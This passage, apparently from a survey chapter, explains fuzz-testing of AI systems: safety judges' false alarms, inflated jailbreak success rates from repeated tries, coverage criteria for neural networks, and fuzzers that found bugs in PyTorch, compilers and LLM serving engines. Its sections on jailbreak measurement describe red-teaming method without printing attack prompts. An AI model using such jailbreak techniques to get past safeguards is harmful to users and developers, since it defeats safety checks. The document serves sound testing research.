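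Much of the gap probably comes from how the researchers chose the answers. People labelled only answers that another judge had flagged as harmful, so every harmless answer in the set was a false alarm. A second judge that makes the same mistakes would flag nearly everything and score about 50%. The result is therefore poor evidence of how accurate judges are on ordinary replies, but good evidence that one judge can't reliably weed out another's false alarms. The paper is also inconsistent about how many of the first judge's alarms were real. Its counts give 22%, but the percentage printed beside them is 78%.

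### Why most alarms can be false

Even a fairly accurate judge produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose a fuzzer collects 100,000 answers, of which 10 are bad. If the judge flags 9 of the bad answers and 2% of the good ones (about 2,000), the fuzzer reports about 2,009 failures, of which only 9 are real. A person who spent a minute on each report would need more than 33 hours to check them all.

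Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give the general formula. If *p* is the true failure rate, the share of answers that the judge flags is, on average,

(catch rate × *p*) + (false-alarm rate × (1 − *p*)).

In the example, the judge would flag 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.02 × 0.9999, or about 2%, of replies. The true failure rate is 0.01%, so a tester who accepted the judge's verdicts would overstate it by a factor of about 200. With a false-alarm rate of 12%, as Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard had on the unaltered replies, only about one alarm in 1,200 would be real. Their false-alarm rate may be lower on everyday conversations, since the test used replies to requests chosen for testing safety.

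A second judge with the same error rates would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first's. It would keep about 8 of the 9 real failures and only 40 of the 2,000 false alarms, so about one in six of the remaining alarms would be real. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges often make the same mistakes, and that for some kinds of request they agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict.

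Fuzzing can make a larger share of the alarms real by steering towards failures. If it raised the share of bad answers to 5%, the same judge would flag 4,500 bad answers and 1,900 good ones, so 70% of the alarms would be real. But a fuzzer that keeps whatever the judge flags can also steer towards the judge's mistakes. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that tried many variants of each prompt had the highest success rate according to the judge, but the lowest after correction for false alarms.

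Judges' errors can also distort comparisons between models. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail half the time and a judge that classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly. If the judge's errors are mostly missed failures for one system and mostly false alarms for the other, it can report failure rates of 46% and 60%.

### Answers that change from one try to the next

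A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses its words, which affects how much its answers to the same prompt vary. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that models' decisions flipped between repeats at a rate of 7.8% at temperature 0, the most stable setting, and 19.4% at temperature 1. Trying each prompt only once put 7.6% of prompts in the wrong class. The paper recommends at least three tries per prompt, which gave 95% agreement.

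Trying a prompt three times is enough to classify it roughly but not to find rare failures. A prompt that produces a harmful answer 1% of the time has a 97% chance of passing all three tries.

Giving an attack more tries per prompt finds more failures, but a higher success rate then doesn't necessarily mean the attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own attack and 31% for a rival. The study gave its own attack 392 tries per prompt and counted one success as enough, while the rival got a single try. A prompt that works only 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent unaltered harmful prompts to a small Llama 2 chat model, 50 times each at a high temperature, and the judge flagged at least one answer for 83% of the prompts. A fuzzer's mutations are therefore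 useful only if they find more failures than repeating the unaltered prompts does.

Repeating a prompt also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of good answers, independently each time, a model that answers a prompt safely 50 times has a 64% chance of being flagged at least once. A fuzzer's log is easier to interpret if it records how many times each prompt was tried and how many tries failed, not just whether any did.

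### When the input is unfair

Sometimes the oracle reports a failure because the test input was bad. An ordinary program can reject an input that makes no sense, but an image classifier accepts any picture of the right size. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, point out that an animal classifier will name an animal even when given a picture of a car. They call an input valid if a person who knows the subject can confidently give it one of the system's labels.

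"When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs" tested five tools that generate images to make classifiers fail. The tools altered handwritten digits, photographs of house numbers and ordinary photographs, and 220 people judged the results, two to each image. Automatic checkers also judged the images, using a network trained to compress and rebuild images like those in the training data and rejecting any image whose rebuilt copy was poor. They rated 84% of the images valid and agreed with people 78% of the time. They sometimes rejected easily readable digits because the background was not fully black, and sometimes accepted pictures that people saw as a meaningless patchwork.

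A valid image could still be an unfair test if the tool had changed which digit it showed. All the digit tests started from a 5, and the tools treated every altered image as still a 5. On house numbers, only 38% of the valid images kept their original label on average. For a tool called Sinvad, people considered 90% of the images valid, but only 9% of those still showed a 5, and one had become a 1. Sinvad counted a failure whenever the classifier no longer labelled the image "5", even if people no longer saw a 5 either.

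Newer image generators are better at preserving the labels of complex pictures. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (2024) found that diffusion models, which build an image by gradually removing noise, preserved up to 93% of labels on complex datasets. The results varied widely by subject. More than 86% of pizza images kept their label, compared with just over half of teddy bear images.

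*DILLEMA* (2025) reports a human check in which 299 of 300 generated images kept their label. That sample came from all the generated images, while Riccio and Tonella looked only at images that had made a classifier fail. Unfair images are more likely to end up in that group, so the two figures are not directly comparable. DILLEMA's street scenes were also less reliable for pedestrians, where an error would matter most. The changes preserved pedestrians in only 84.6% of cases, which appears to mean 11 of the 13 on which the raters agreed. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) still relies on human raters, but also measures how often they can't decide whether an image has kept its label.

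Text prompts can be unfair too. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 prompts from an earlier study that were meant to violate AI companies' usage policies. One was a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable reading of the policies forbids. They judged that, of ten prompts about political activities, answering one would clearly break OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not. The earlier study had reported jailbreak success rates above 80% in that category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A fuzzer that used such prompts as seeds would repeat the mistake in every variant.

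## Can activity inside a neural network guide the search for failures?

Even with a reliable oracle, a fuzzer has to select which of the tests that found no failure to mutate again, and code coverage is little help in selecting them when the target is a neural network. In *TensorFuzz*, Odena and Goodfellow (2018) explain that the software that runs a network has many branches, but many of them depend on the network's size and layout, which don't change between inputs.

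*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) measured code coverage on 15 networks that recognised handwritten digits or objects in photographs, steered a car, or detected malicious PDF files and Android apps. On every network, ten randomly chosen inputs ran all of the tracked code, so a fuzzer guided by code coverage would have had no new code to reach after those ten tests.

### Neuron coverage on four units

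Pei and colleagues proposed counting a network's units, or neurons, instead of lines of code. **Neuron coverage** is the share of units whose activation exceeds a threshold *t* on at least one test input:

neuron coverage = (units with activation above *t* on at least one input) / (all units).

Suppose a network has four units, the threshold is 0.5, and two inputs produce these activations:

| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 |
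|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Input B | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Input A activates units 1 and 3, so coverage is 2 of 4 units, or 50%. Input B activates units 1 and 4. Unit 4 is new, so coverage rises to 75% and the fuzzer keeps B as a seed. Coverage depends heavily on the threshold. At 0.15, input B also activates unit 2, and the same two inputs give 100% coverage.

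On the real networks, the ten inputs that ran all the code activated at most about 33% of the units at a threshold of 0.75, and less than 2% in the photograph classifiers, so a fuzzer has many units left to activate. The activations also reflect what an image shows. In a digit classifier with 268 units, where each image activated roughly 84, two images of the same digit shared about 74 active units on average, while images of different digits shared about 46. So raising coverage probably pushes a fuzzer towards different kinds of input, but the experiment doesn't show that mistakes are more common among inputs that activate new units.

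### DeepXplore looks for disagreement

DeepXplore, the program that Pei and colleagues built in 2017, combined neuron coverage with differential testing of several networks trained for the same task:

1. Choose a seed image that all the networks put in the same class, such as "car", and pick one network at random.
2. Pick a unit that no test has activated yet.
3. Use the networks' weights to calculate how a small change to each pixel would affect the chosen network's score for "car", the other networks' scores for "car", and the activation of the chosen unit.
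4. Change the pixels slightly, in the direction that lowers the chosen network's score and raises the other values.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the networks disagree, then save the image and move to the next seed.

In symbols, the program tries to maximise

Σ *F*ₖ(*x*)[*c*] − λ₁ *F*ⱼ(*x*)[*c*] + λ₂ *f*ₙ(*x*).

Here *F*ⱼ(*x*)[*c*] is the chosen network's score for the original class *c*, the sum adds the other networks' scores for that class, and *f*ₙ(*x*) is the activation of the chosen unit. The number λ₁ sets how strongly the search pushes down the chosen network's score, and λ₂ sets the weight given to coverage. The user can also restrict the changes, for example to brightening or darkening the whole image.

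Starting from 2,000 seeds each time, DeepXplore found between 789 and 2,000 disagreements per network, at an average of about one a second on a laptop. In one, a driving network correctly steered left on a photograph of a road but steered right, towards the guard rail, on a slightly darker copy.

It's less clear how much neuron coverage contributed. Pei and colleagues ran the program on digits three times with the coverage term off (λ₂ = 0) and three times with it on (λ₂ = 1). With the term on, coverage rose by just over one percentage point and the number of disagreements fell by 10% to 14%. They argue that the count is a poor measure, because tiny changes to one bad image can produce many more with the same cause, and that the coverage term made the images more diverse. But they measured diversity as the average pixel distance between each new image and its seed. The program could only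 brighten or darken the digits in this experiment, so the increase in diversity may largely be a bigger change in brightness. The increase is therefore weak evidence that coverage led to new kinds of failure.

### TensorFuzz looks for unfamiliar activations

Odena and Goodfellow thought neuron coverage was too easy to satisfy, citing a finding that 25 random images were enough to cover nearly all the neurons in a digit classifier. Pei and colleagues covered only 58% to 84% of the neurons in their digit classifiers with all 10,000 test images. The networks differed, but the activation threshold probably explains much of the gap. Pei and colleagues counted a neuron as covered only if its activation exceeded 0.75, while the usual definition counts any activation above zero.

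Neuron coverage also misses unusual combinations of active units, because it treats each unit separately. In the four-unit example, a third input, C, might produce activations of 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9. Only units 3 and 4 exceed 0.5, and earlier inputs have already covered both, so coverage stays at 75%. The fuzzer therefore discards C, even though no earlier input activated those two units together.

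TensorFuzz instead treats the activations as coordinates and keeps an input if it is further than a chosen distance *L* from every input already kept. It uses straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squared differences. The distance from C to A is √(0.8² + 0² + 0.3² + 0.9²), or about 1.24, and from C to B it is about 1.01. If *L* is 0.5, the fuzzer keeps C. It would discard an input with activations of 0.7, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, which is only 0.22 from B. Without a minimum distance, almost every input would count as new. The fuzzer doesn't need to record every unit, and Odena and Goodfellow often got good results from the last layer or the one before it.

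They tested the method on three faults. The first was a calculation that ends in "not a number", the computer's marker for an undefined result. They deliberately used a badly written formula in a digit classifier so that this fault could occur. For the second, they stored a classifier's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32, a common way to save memory, and looked for images that the two versions classified differently. For the third, they tried to get a small text generator trained on Shakespeare to produce any of ten forbidden words.

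| Fault | TensorFuzz | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| "Not a number" | Found in all 10 runs | Found in none of 10 runs |
| Disagreement between the 32-bit and 16-bit versions | Found for 70% of the images tried | No new disagreements |
| Forbidden words | 6 of 10 in 24 hours | 1 of 10 in 24 hours |

The two versions of the classifier had agreed on all 10,000 ordinary test images, so a standard accuracy test would have missed these disagreements. The comparison with random search makes this better evidence for guidance than DeepXplore's results. But the networks were small, one fault was deliberate, and the forbidden-word result comes from a single run of each method. TensorFuzz may also have had an advantage on the first fault. Undefined results tend to come from extreme numbers, which a search for unfamiliar activations is likely to reach, but other failures, such as misreading a stop sign,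 can occur without any unusual activation.

Researchers soon proposed finer versions of neuron coverage. One divides the range of values that each unit produced during training into sections and counts how many sections the tests have reached. Another counts the units that have produced values outside that range during testing. *DeepHunter* (2018) describes a fuzzer that used six such criteria to guide its search. The fuzzer found inputs that produced wrong answers, and inputs that caused failures in a version of the network using lower-precision numbers.

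### Does higher coverage mean more failures?

All three programs found failures, but random changes to an image can find them too. Critics soon questioned whether coverage was a good guide to finding failures. Coverage criteria divide a network's activity into regions, and some critics argued that images that fool the network are spread throughout these regions. If so, reaching a new region does little to help find a failure. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that raising coverage does not help make a network more robust, meaning better able to give the right answer when someone alters its input.

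Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) made the most detailed criticism in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* They altered sets of 100 images using two standard attacks, which calculate small pixel changes that make a network give a wrong answer. They also gave the attacks a second goal of spreading activity more evenly across the units, which usually raised neuron coverage. They varied the weight of this goal and other settings to produce 2,095 sets of altered images for eight networks, including two that steered cars.

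For each combination of network, attack and one of four thresholds, they calculated the correlation between the neuron coverage of a set of images and the share of those images that the network got wrong. Only two of the 64 correlations were strongly positive, and 33 were negative. Most would be strongly positive if coverage were a good guide to failures. For one digit classifier under one attack, the correlation was −0.67 at a threshold of zero and 0.76 at a threshold of 0.2, so the choice of threshold could reverse the conclusion.

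Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that raising coverage makes it harder to generate effective tests. As they increased the weight of the second goal from zero to its maximum, the attacks' average success rate fell from 65% to 35%. Some of this drop is expected because an attack with two goals has to compromise between them. At the three thresholds above zero, the average correlations were all between −0.08 and 0.09. Their data therefore better support the claim that neuron coverage is only weakly related to failures than the claim that it is harmful.

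They also found that raising coverage can make tests less varied. They took 30 images of each digit that a classifier had labelled correctly and altered them to increase coverage. Coverage rose by about 40%, but the classifier labelled 45% of the altered images as an 8. Images of 8s tend to activate more units, so the easiest way to raise coverage was to make other digits look more like an 8 to the network. This weakens the argument that a coverage-guided search finds fewer failures but a wider range of them.

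Higher coverage also tended to produce less natural images. Many of the driving scenes generated by DeepXplore and DeepTest, another coverage-guided tool, were completely white but still carried their original steering labels, an extreme case of an invalid input. Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against using neuron coverage as the goal of a search, as a coverage-guided fuzzer does, but they don't call it useless.

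### Measuring whole layers

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) accepted that the existing coverage criteria had little to do with the quality of a set of tests. They attributed this to the criteria treating each unit separately and reducing its activation to a yes or no. Their replacement, Neural Coverage (NLC), measures how widely a layer's activations vary across the tests and which units rise and fall together.

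The calculation uses covariance. For two units, take each unit's difference from its own average on every test, multiply the two differences, and average the products. The covariance of a unit with itself is its variance. For a layer with *m* units, the score is

NLC = (1/*m*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ |cov(*i*, *j*)|,

and the score for the network is the sum over its layers. There is no threshold to choose. Yuan and colleagues describe the measure's ability to find prediction errors as promising.

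*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) objects that a coverage measure should never fall when someone adds a test. If a layer has one unit and two tests produce activations of +10 and −10, the average is zero and the variance is 100. Adding two tests with activations of +5 and −5 lowers the variance to 62.5.

Yuan and colleagues had proposed fixing this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but then the score depends on the order of the tests. If +5 and −5 come first, the score rises to 25, and adding +10 and −10 raises it to 62.5. If +10 and −10 come first, the score reaches 100 and stays there, because the fuzzer ignores the other two. In experiments on real networks, Kim and colleagues found that changing the order could lower the score by up to 10.42%. The score also has no maximum, so a tester can't use it to decide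 when to stop.

These flaws matter less to a fuzzer, which mainly needs a score to increase, and Kim and colleagues agree that NLC could still be useful for generating tests. Their other objection is more relevant to finding failures. Yuan and colleagues compared criteria by assuming that a more diverse set of tests should score higher. This checks how well a criterion measures diversity, but a diverse set of tests may still miss failures.

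Surprise adequacy, another family of criteria, compares a test's activations with those the network produced on its training data. An input is surprising if its activations are far from the training activations, and a tester might expect more mistakes on such inputs because they are unlike the data the network learned from. Yan and colleagues (2020) compared this family with criteria that count units and found that the two complement each other, which suggests that neither is enough alone.

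### Coverage of language models

Most of this work used image classifiers. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, tested seven criteria on transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. The criteria included neuron coverage, the finer versions that use training ranges, and NLC. The models date from 2018 to 2023 and have between 12 million and 7 billion weights. The tasks included classifying news, judging whether a review is positive, and translating and summarising text.

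Size limited the choice of criteria. NLC stores a number for every pair of units in a layer, so a layer with 10,000 units needs a table of 100 million entries. Ren and colleagues ruled out criteria that count combinations of active units because these grow even faster. A group of 20 units has about a million possible on-off patterns.

To test whether coverage responds to errors or only to novelty, they added noise to texts and compared the ones the model then misclassified with the ones it didn't. Both groups were new to the model, so both could raise coverage. The misclassified texts raised it by only 0.32% more than the others. A fuzzer guided by coverage would therefore have had almost no signal for telling which of two new texts was closer to a failure.

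The criteria did better as measures of variety. In 26 of 33 configurations, coverage correctly reflected how widely spread the tests were, and in 30 of 33 it correctly reflected how evenly they covered the categories. This fits the older finding that images of different digits activate different units. A developer could use coverage to notice that a test set consists mostly of sports stories, although counting the stories by topic would be easier if they are already labelled.

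Ren and colleagues also added coverage guidance to a program that generates altered texts. This increased the number of texts that made the model fail by 4.56% according to the paper's abstract, or 3.35% according to its introduction. With a gain this small, a tester might do better to use the extra computing time for more unguided tests. TensorFuzz had a larger advantage over random search, but on much smaller networks and with faults chosen to demonstrate the method. Coverage guidance can beat random search, but there is little evidence that it does so by a useful margin on language models.

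The study leaves chatbots largely untested. Its largest model is small by current standards, and none of its tasks measures whether a model refuses a dangerous request. Such refusals might be easier to detect in a model's activations than a misread film review, but the study provides no evidence either way. Testers with only black-box access can't use these measures.

Researchers are still developing the approach. In *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025) survey the field, which they say has gained prominence. *MCM-DeepFuzz* (2026) combines six coverage criteria with a configurable set of mutations, and Ren and colleagues also recommend using several criteria together. Combining criteria may help if each detects something different, but it requires more computation, and if the individual criteria barely respond to errors, the combination may barely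 respond too.

### Why code coverage still works for libraries

Code coverage remains useful for testing deep-learning libraries. FlashFuzz, a 2025 fuzzer for these libraries, relies on it. People write library code line by line, with separate branches for different cases. A function that averages a list of numbers might have one branch for ordinary lists, another for empty ones, and a third for lists stored on a graphics chip. As with the toy calculator's division code, a test can expose a bug in a branch only if it runs that branch.

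A test can reach the branch that contains a bug and still miss it, because some bugs also need a particular value. Harel-Canada and colleagues point to research that questions how well code coverage predicts the number of bugs a set of tests will find. But tests can't find a bug in code they never run.

Neuron coverage offers no such guarantee. The computer usually calculates every unit's activation for every input, so a unit below the threshold has still run. The tester chooses the threshold, and an activation below it can still affect the answer. A wrong answer also usually depends on many weights together, so there is no single faulty unit for a test to reach. If a classifier mistakes a muddy stop sign for a speed limit sign, every unit involved may already have exceeded the threshold on photographs that were classified correctly.

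## What has fuzzing found in the software that runs AI models?

A model needs other software to compute with its weights. Developers usually write the model in Python and call functions from a library such as PyTorch or TensorFlow. Most of those functions call a kernel, a piece of fast C++ code that does the arithmetic, and a library often has separate kernels for ordinary processors (CPUs) and graphics chips (GPUs). A compiler may then merge several functions into one to save time, before an inference engine runs the finished model.

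If PyTorch multiplied matrices of some unusual size incorrectly, every model that used matrices of that size would inherit the error, however carefully its developers had trained it. The developers would see only a bad answer and would probably blame the model.

### Why random calls rarely get far

Code coverage can guide a fuzzer through a library, but the fuzzer first has to get past the library's input checks. *May the Feedback Be with You!* gives an example from WhiteFox, a fuzzer that uses language models to test compilers. WhiteFox generated a PyTorch program that multiplies a matrix X by a matrix Y and then adds Y to the product. The multiplication works only if X has as many columns as Y has rows, and the product has as many rows as X and as many columns as Y.

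- WhiteFox gave both matrices 2 rows and 10 columns. X had 10 columns but Y had only 2 rows, so PyTorch stopped with an error message before multiplying anything.
- If X has 2 rows and 2 columns instead, the multiplication works and the product has 2 rows and 10 columns. Y has the same shape, so the addition works too.

Suppose a fuzzer is already set up to supply the two matrices the program needs, and picks each number of rows and columns at random from 1 to 10. Only 10% of tests would get past the multiplication, and about 3% would get past both steps, allowing for PyTorch's ability to add a single row to every row of a larger matrix. Many functions have more rules than this. A fuzzer that fed in raw random bytes, as Miller's did, would do far worse.

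Software should respond to an invalid call with an error message, so a rejected test usually shows only that the check works. Language models also write invalid tests. A manual check found that 290 of 610 WhiteFox tests (48%) were invalid. *May the Feedback Be with You!* introduces FUEL, a fuzzer that gives the error message to a language model and asks it to repair the test. In one campaign, FUEL repaired 121 of 228 invalid programs. Of those repaired, 32 reached new code and two exposed new bugs.

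### Where fuzzers get the rules

Earlier fuzzers got the rules for valid calls from several sources. DocTer, for example, takes the permitted types, shapes and ranges of values from a library's documentation. *Deep Learning Library Testing* (2024) points out that only some functions have documentation detailed enough for this, which limits how well DocTer can test less common functions.

FreeFuzz collects open-source code that calls the library and runs it on a modified copy of the library that records the inputs. It then changes the recorded types and values at random. According to *Benchmarking Deep Learning Fuzzers* (2023), FreeFuzz also picks boundary values at random, while DocTer uses rules to choose them. If a function rarely appears in the collected code, FreeFuzz has few recorded inputs to change.

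TitanFuzz (2023) relies on what language models have learned from large amounts of code. One model writes short programs that call the library, and a second fills in missing parts to make variants. Nobody has to write down the rules, but using a language model to produce the tests makes the fuzzer slow.

### FlashFuzz: using the language model once

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Testing Deep Learning Library APIs* (Qin, Naziri and colleagues, 2025) describes FlashFuzz, a tool that uses a language model to write a harness for each library function. A harness is a small program that turns a string of bytes into a call to the function. Once the harness works, LibFuzzer can mutate the bytes at full speed without further help from the model.

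The harness for `fmod`, a PyTorch function that calculates remainders, works like this:

1. **Choose the type of number.** `fmod` accepts 12 types, and the first byte in the example is 19. Dividing 19 by 12 leaves a remainder of 7, which stands for 32-bit decimal numbers.
2. **Choose the number of dimensions.** The second byte is 10. Dividing it by 4 leaves 2, so the harness makes a two-dimensional array.
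3. **Choose the size.** The next eight bytes give the length of each side in the same way, here 3 and 4.
4. **Fill the array.** The harness takes the 12 numbers it needs from the remaining bytes.

Because the harness uses remainders, even a large byte gives a permitted type and size. If the fuzzer changes the first byte from 19 to 20, the array holds 8-bit whole numbers instead. Some harnesses also copy a size from one input to another. For the matrix program above, a harness could give Y as many rows as X has columns, so the multiplication would always work. LibFuzzer ran the `fmod` harness and found a large negative number that crashed the function.

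FlashFuzz used a language model to produce working harnesses for 1,151 of 1,576 PyTorch functions and 662 of 1,452 TensorFlow functions. Most of the failures were harnesses that did not compile.

Qin and colleagues compared FlashFuzz with TitanFuzz and with ACETest and PathFinder, which both work out valid inputs from the library's C++ code. Each tool had ten minutes per function, and each comparison used only functions that both tools supported. The table shows how many different crashes each tool found.

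| Compared with | PyTorch: FlashFuzz | PyTorch: other tool | TensorFlow: FlashFuzz | TensorFlow: other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACETest | 5 | 0 | 21 | 3 |
| PathFinder | 5 | 0 | 16 | 5 |
| TitanFuzz | 17 | 1 | 25 | 13 |

Some of the TensorFlow crashes may be false alarms. FlashFuzz calls the C++ code directly, but TensorFlow checks some inputs only in Python, so an ordinary user might not be able to cause the same crash.

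Qin and colleagues present the results as evidence for coverage guidance, but speed may explain much of the difference. On the PyTorch functions that both tools tested, FlashFuzz ran 244 million inputs and TitanFuzz ran 207,000, with similar shares of valid inputs (66% and 61%). The study did not test FlashFuzz with coverage guidance switched off, so its results don't show how much of the difference came from guidance and how much from speed. On TensorFlow, FlashFuzz reached only slightly more code than TitanFuzz but found almost twice as many crashes.

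The researchers then ran FlashFuzz for eight hours on each function and reported 47 potential bugs. One was in a PyTorch function that lists combinations. FlashFuzz called it with 11 numbers and set it to list every combination of ten, with repeats allowed. There are 184,756 of these, but the function first builds every ordered sequence of ten, about 26 billion, and then filters them. It ran short of memory and hung. Other users later reported similar problems with it.

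Of the 42 bugs that developers confirmed or had not yet ruled on, 14 were cases where the CPU and the GPU gave different results. Most of the rest were crashes. Checking each potential bug by hand took the researchers 10 to 30 minutes, partly because they had to rewrite the bytes that triggered the failure as a Python program that a developer could run.

### DFUZZ: taking test ideas from existing checks

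Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) reasoned in *Your Fix Is My Exploit* that when one function in a library checks for a particular bad input, the developers of similar functions may have forgotten that input. Their fuzzer, DFUZZ, uses the language model GPT-3.5 to turn each check into a general test idea, then tries the idea on other functions.

For example, one PyTorch function replaces every number in an array with its absolute value. It can't handle complex numbers (numbers with an imaginary part), so its code checks for them and stops with an error. GPT-3.5 used this check to come up with the test idea "use an array of complex numbers". DFUZZ tried this idea on `torch.all`, which tests whether every element of an array counts as true, and got different results on the CPU and the GPU. PyTorch's developers gave the bug high priority.

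In a trial, GPT-3.5 correctly identified the unusual input for 70 of 73 checks. DFUZZ collected 132 test ideas from PyTorch's code. These exposed 10 bugs in PyTorch and 27 in TensorFlow, so ideas from one library can expose bugs in another. Of the 37 bugs, 28 were crashes, mostly because a function lacked a check.

The evidence that DFUZZ beats earlier fuzzers is less direct. Zhang and colleagues found that 24 of the 37 bugs were already present in older versions of the libraries, which TitanFuzz and a related fuzzer, FuzzGPT, had tested. They searched developer forums for earlier reports of the bugs and infer that those fuzzers missed them. But they did not run the other fuzzers on the new versions. TitanFuzz had also spent only 60 seconds on each function in its original experiments, so a longer run might have found some of the same bugs.

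### Compilers that change the answer

A compiler is supposed to make a model faster without changing its results. FUEL checks for changed results with differential testing, comparing each program's results in the library's ordinary mode with its results after compilation.

One of its PyTorch programs padded an array, split it into two halves and subtracted one from the other. One of the results was −1.7754 in ordinary mode but −2.3608 when the program was compiled, with no crash or error message. The compiler had merged the steps and wrongly assumed that a value which could be zero was always positive. PyTorch's developers gave the bug their highest priority and fixed it. A model affected by such a bug could pass all its tests in ordinary mode and still give wrong answers once compiled.

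FUEL can also use one bug to look for others. It found that the compiled version of an operation that shifts bits to the right gave wrong results. Its language model then suggested testing the opposite operation, the left shift, which also gave wrong results.

In a 24-hour comparison on PyTorch, the fuzzer that ran the fewest tests found the most bugs. FUEL ran 3,587 tests and found eight bugs. NeuRI, a fuzzer that combines operations at random without a language model, ran 632,310 and found two. TitanFuzz ran 40,721 and found none, although it reached slightly more code than FUEL.

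These counts are small, so another run might rank the tools differently, but they suggest that speed helps less here than it did for FlashFuzz. TitanFuzz tests functions one at a time, so however many tests it runs, it can't find the many compiler bugs that appear only when the compiler combines several functions.

### Requests that interfere with each other

An inference engine creates a further risk because requests from different people share its memory. The engine processes many requests in a batch to save work. It also stores intermediate results in a **KV cache** so that it doesn't have to reprocess the same text for every new word. Requests that start with the same text can share parts of this cache. If the engine matches stored results to the wrong request, one person's activity can affect another person's answer.

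Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe GRIEF, a University of Maryland fuzzer for such faults, in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing*. They used it to test two widely used open-source engines, vLLM and SGLang. Each test is a timed schedule of overlapping requests. GRIEF mutates a schedule by moving a request earlier or later, cancelling one halfway through, or joining parts of two schedules. It keeps schedules that cause odd behaviour or put the engine under heavy load.

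A changed answer doesn't prove that the engine is faulty, since tiny rounding differences can tip a model from one word to another. GRIEF therefore replays a suspicious schedule with the model's random word choice switched off, and finds the first word where the two answers differ. It then calculates

Δ = log(probability of the replayed word) − log(probability of the original word),

using the probabilities from the replay. If these are 0.41 and 0.40, Δ is about 0.02 and the difference is probably harmless. If they are 0.95 and 0.001, Δ is about 6.9, and GRIEF treats the difference as a sign of a real fault. (These numbers are invented, and the tester chooses the cut-off.)

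In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues measured how one cache bug affected a model's answers to school maths problems. In one problem, a woman gets 24 baby outfits from a friend, twice as many at a party, and 15 from her mother. The correct total is 24 + 48 + 15 = 87. The model gave 87 in all ten trials when its request ran alone. When a request that triggered the bug ran at the same time, it answered 63 in all ten, because it left out the friend's 24. Its explanation was otherwise clear and fluent. Ordinary requests running at the same time did not affect the model's answers, so sharing the engine was not enough to cause the error.

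Another bug let one user hold up everyone else. A single client repeatedly sent vLLM the same kind of permitted request, one at a time, while eight other clients used the server. Before this began, the other clients typically waited 12 milliseconds for the first piece of an answer. During the 47 minutes of interference, only 16 of their requests received a first piece, typically after 19 seconds. The server reported no errors, and speeds returned to normal when the interfering client stopped.

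GRIEF also crashed SGLang within about two minutes of fuzzing, using a schedule of 53 events. SGLang could handle each condition in the schedule separately but crashed when they occurred together. The crash came late enough that the server had logged mostly successful responses just before it.

Tests that send one request at a time can't find these faults, because nothing else is using the cache or competing for the engine. A developer who received a complaint about the answer 63 would probably send the same question again, get 87, and reasonably conclude that the model had made a random mistake, since language models do get sums wrong. Replacing or retraining the model would not help. The developer would need a record of what else the server was doing at the time, which GRIEF saves for every test.

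Brachfeld (2026) reports in a University of Maryland news release that, in some cases, one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session. This would be more serious than a wrong answer to a maths problem, but Brachfeld does not say which engine was affected or how much text leaked. The experiment with the maths problems did not show such a leak. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the text of the triggering request with two unrelated texts, the wrong answers stayed exactly the same, so they did not depend on what the other user had written. The leaked prompts presumably came from a different fault.

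All these tests ran on the researchers' own servers, and the fuzzing campaigns used a very small model. Commercial services may limit how often each user can send requests, or keep customers on separate servers. An attacker also could not choose a particular victim or wrong answer. The experiments therefore show that the engines had real faults, but not how often those faults affect chatbot users.

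### How many of the bugs were fixed

Researchers often report serious bugs to Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each accepted security flaw an identifier. The table shows the status of each fuzzer's reports when the source was published.

| Fuzzer | Source | Bugs reported | Developers confirmed or reproduced | Fixed | CVE identifiers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
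| DFUZZ | Zhang and colleagues | 37 | 27 | 8 | Not given |
| FlashFuzz | Qin and colleagues | 47 | 41 | 8 | Not given |
| FUEL | *May the Feedback Be with You!* | 104 | 93 | 53 | 14 |
| GRIEF | Brachfeld | 16 | 10 | Not given | 4 |

The GRIEF figures date from July 2026. In their paper two months earlier, Zhao and colleagues had counted 15 vulnerabilities, 10 of them confirmed, and two CVE identifiers. They classified only 13 by type: seven involved corrupted data or poor separation between users, four were slowdowns and two were crashes. Developers had confirmed all seven in the first group, two of the slowdowns and one of the crashes.

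Most reports were real bugs, so false alarms are a smaller problem here than in chatbot testing. The researchers had already filtered the reports, and a crash or a clear numerical disagreement is easier to verify than a harmful reply. Developers rejected four of FlashFuzz's reports, either because the function worked as documented or because the CPU and GPU results were close enough. They rejected five of FUEL's because the numerical differences were too small to matter.

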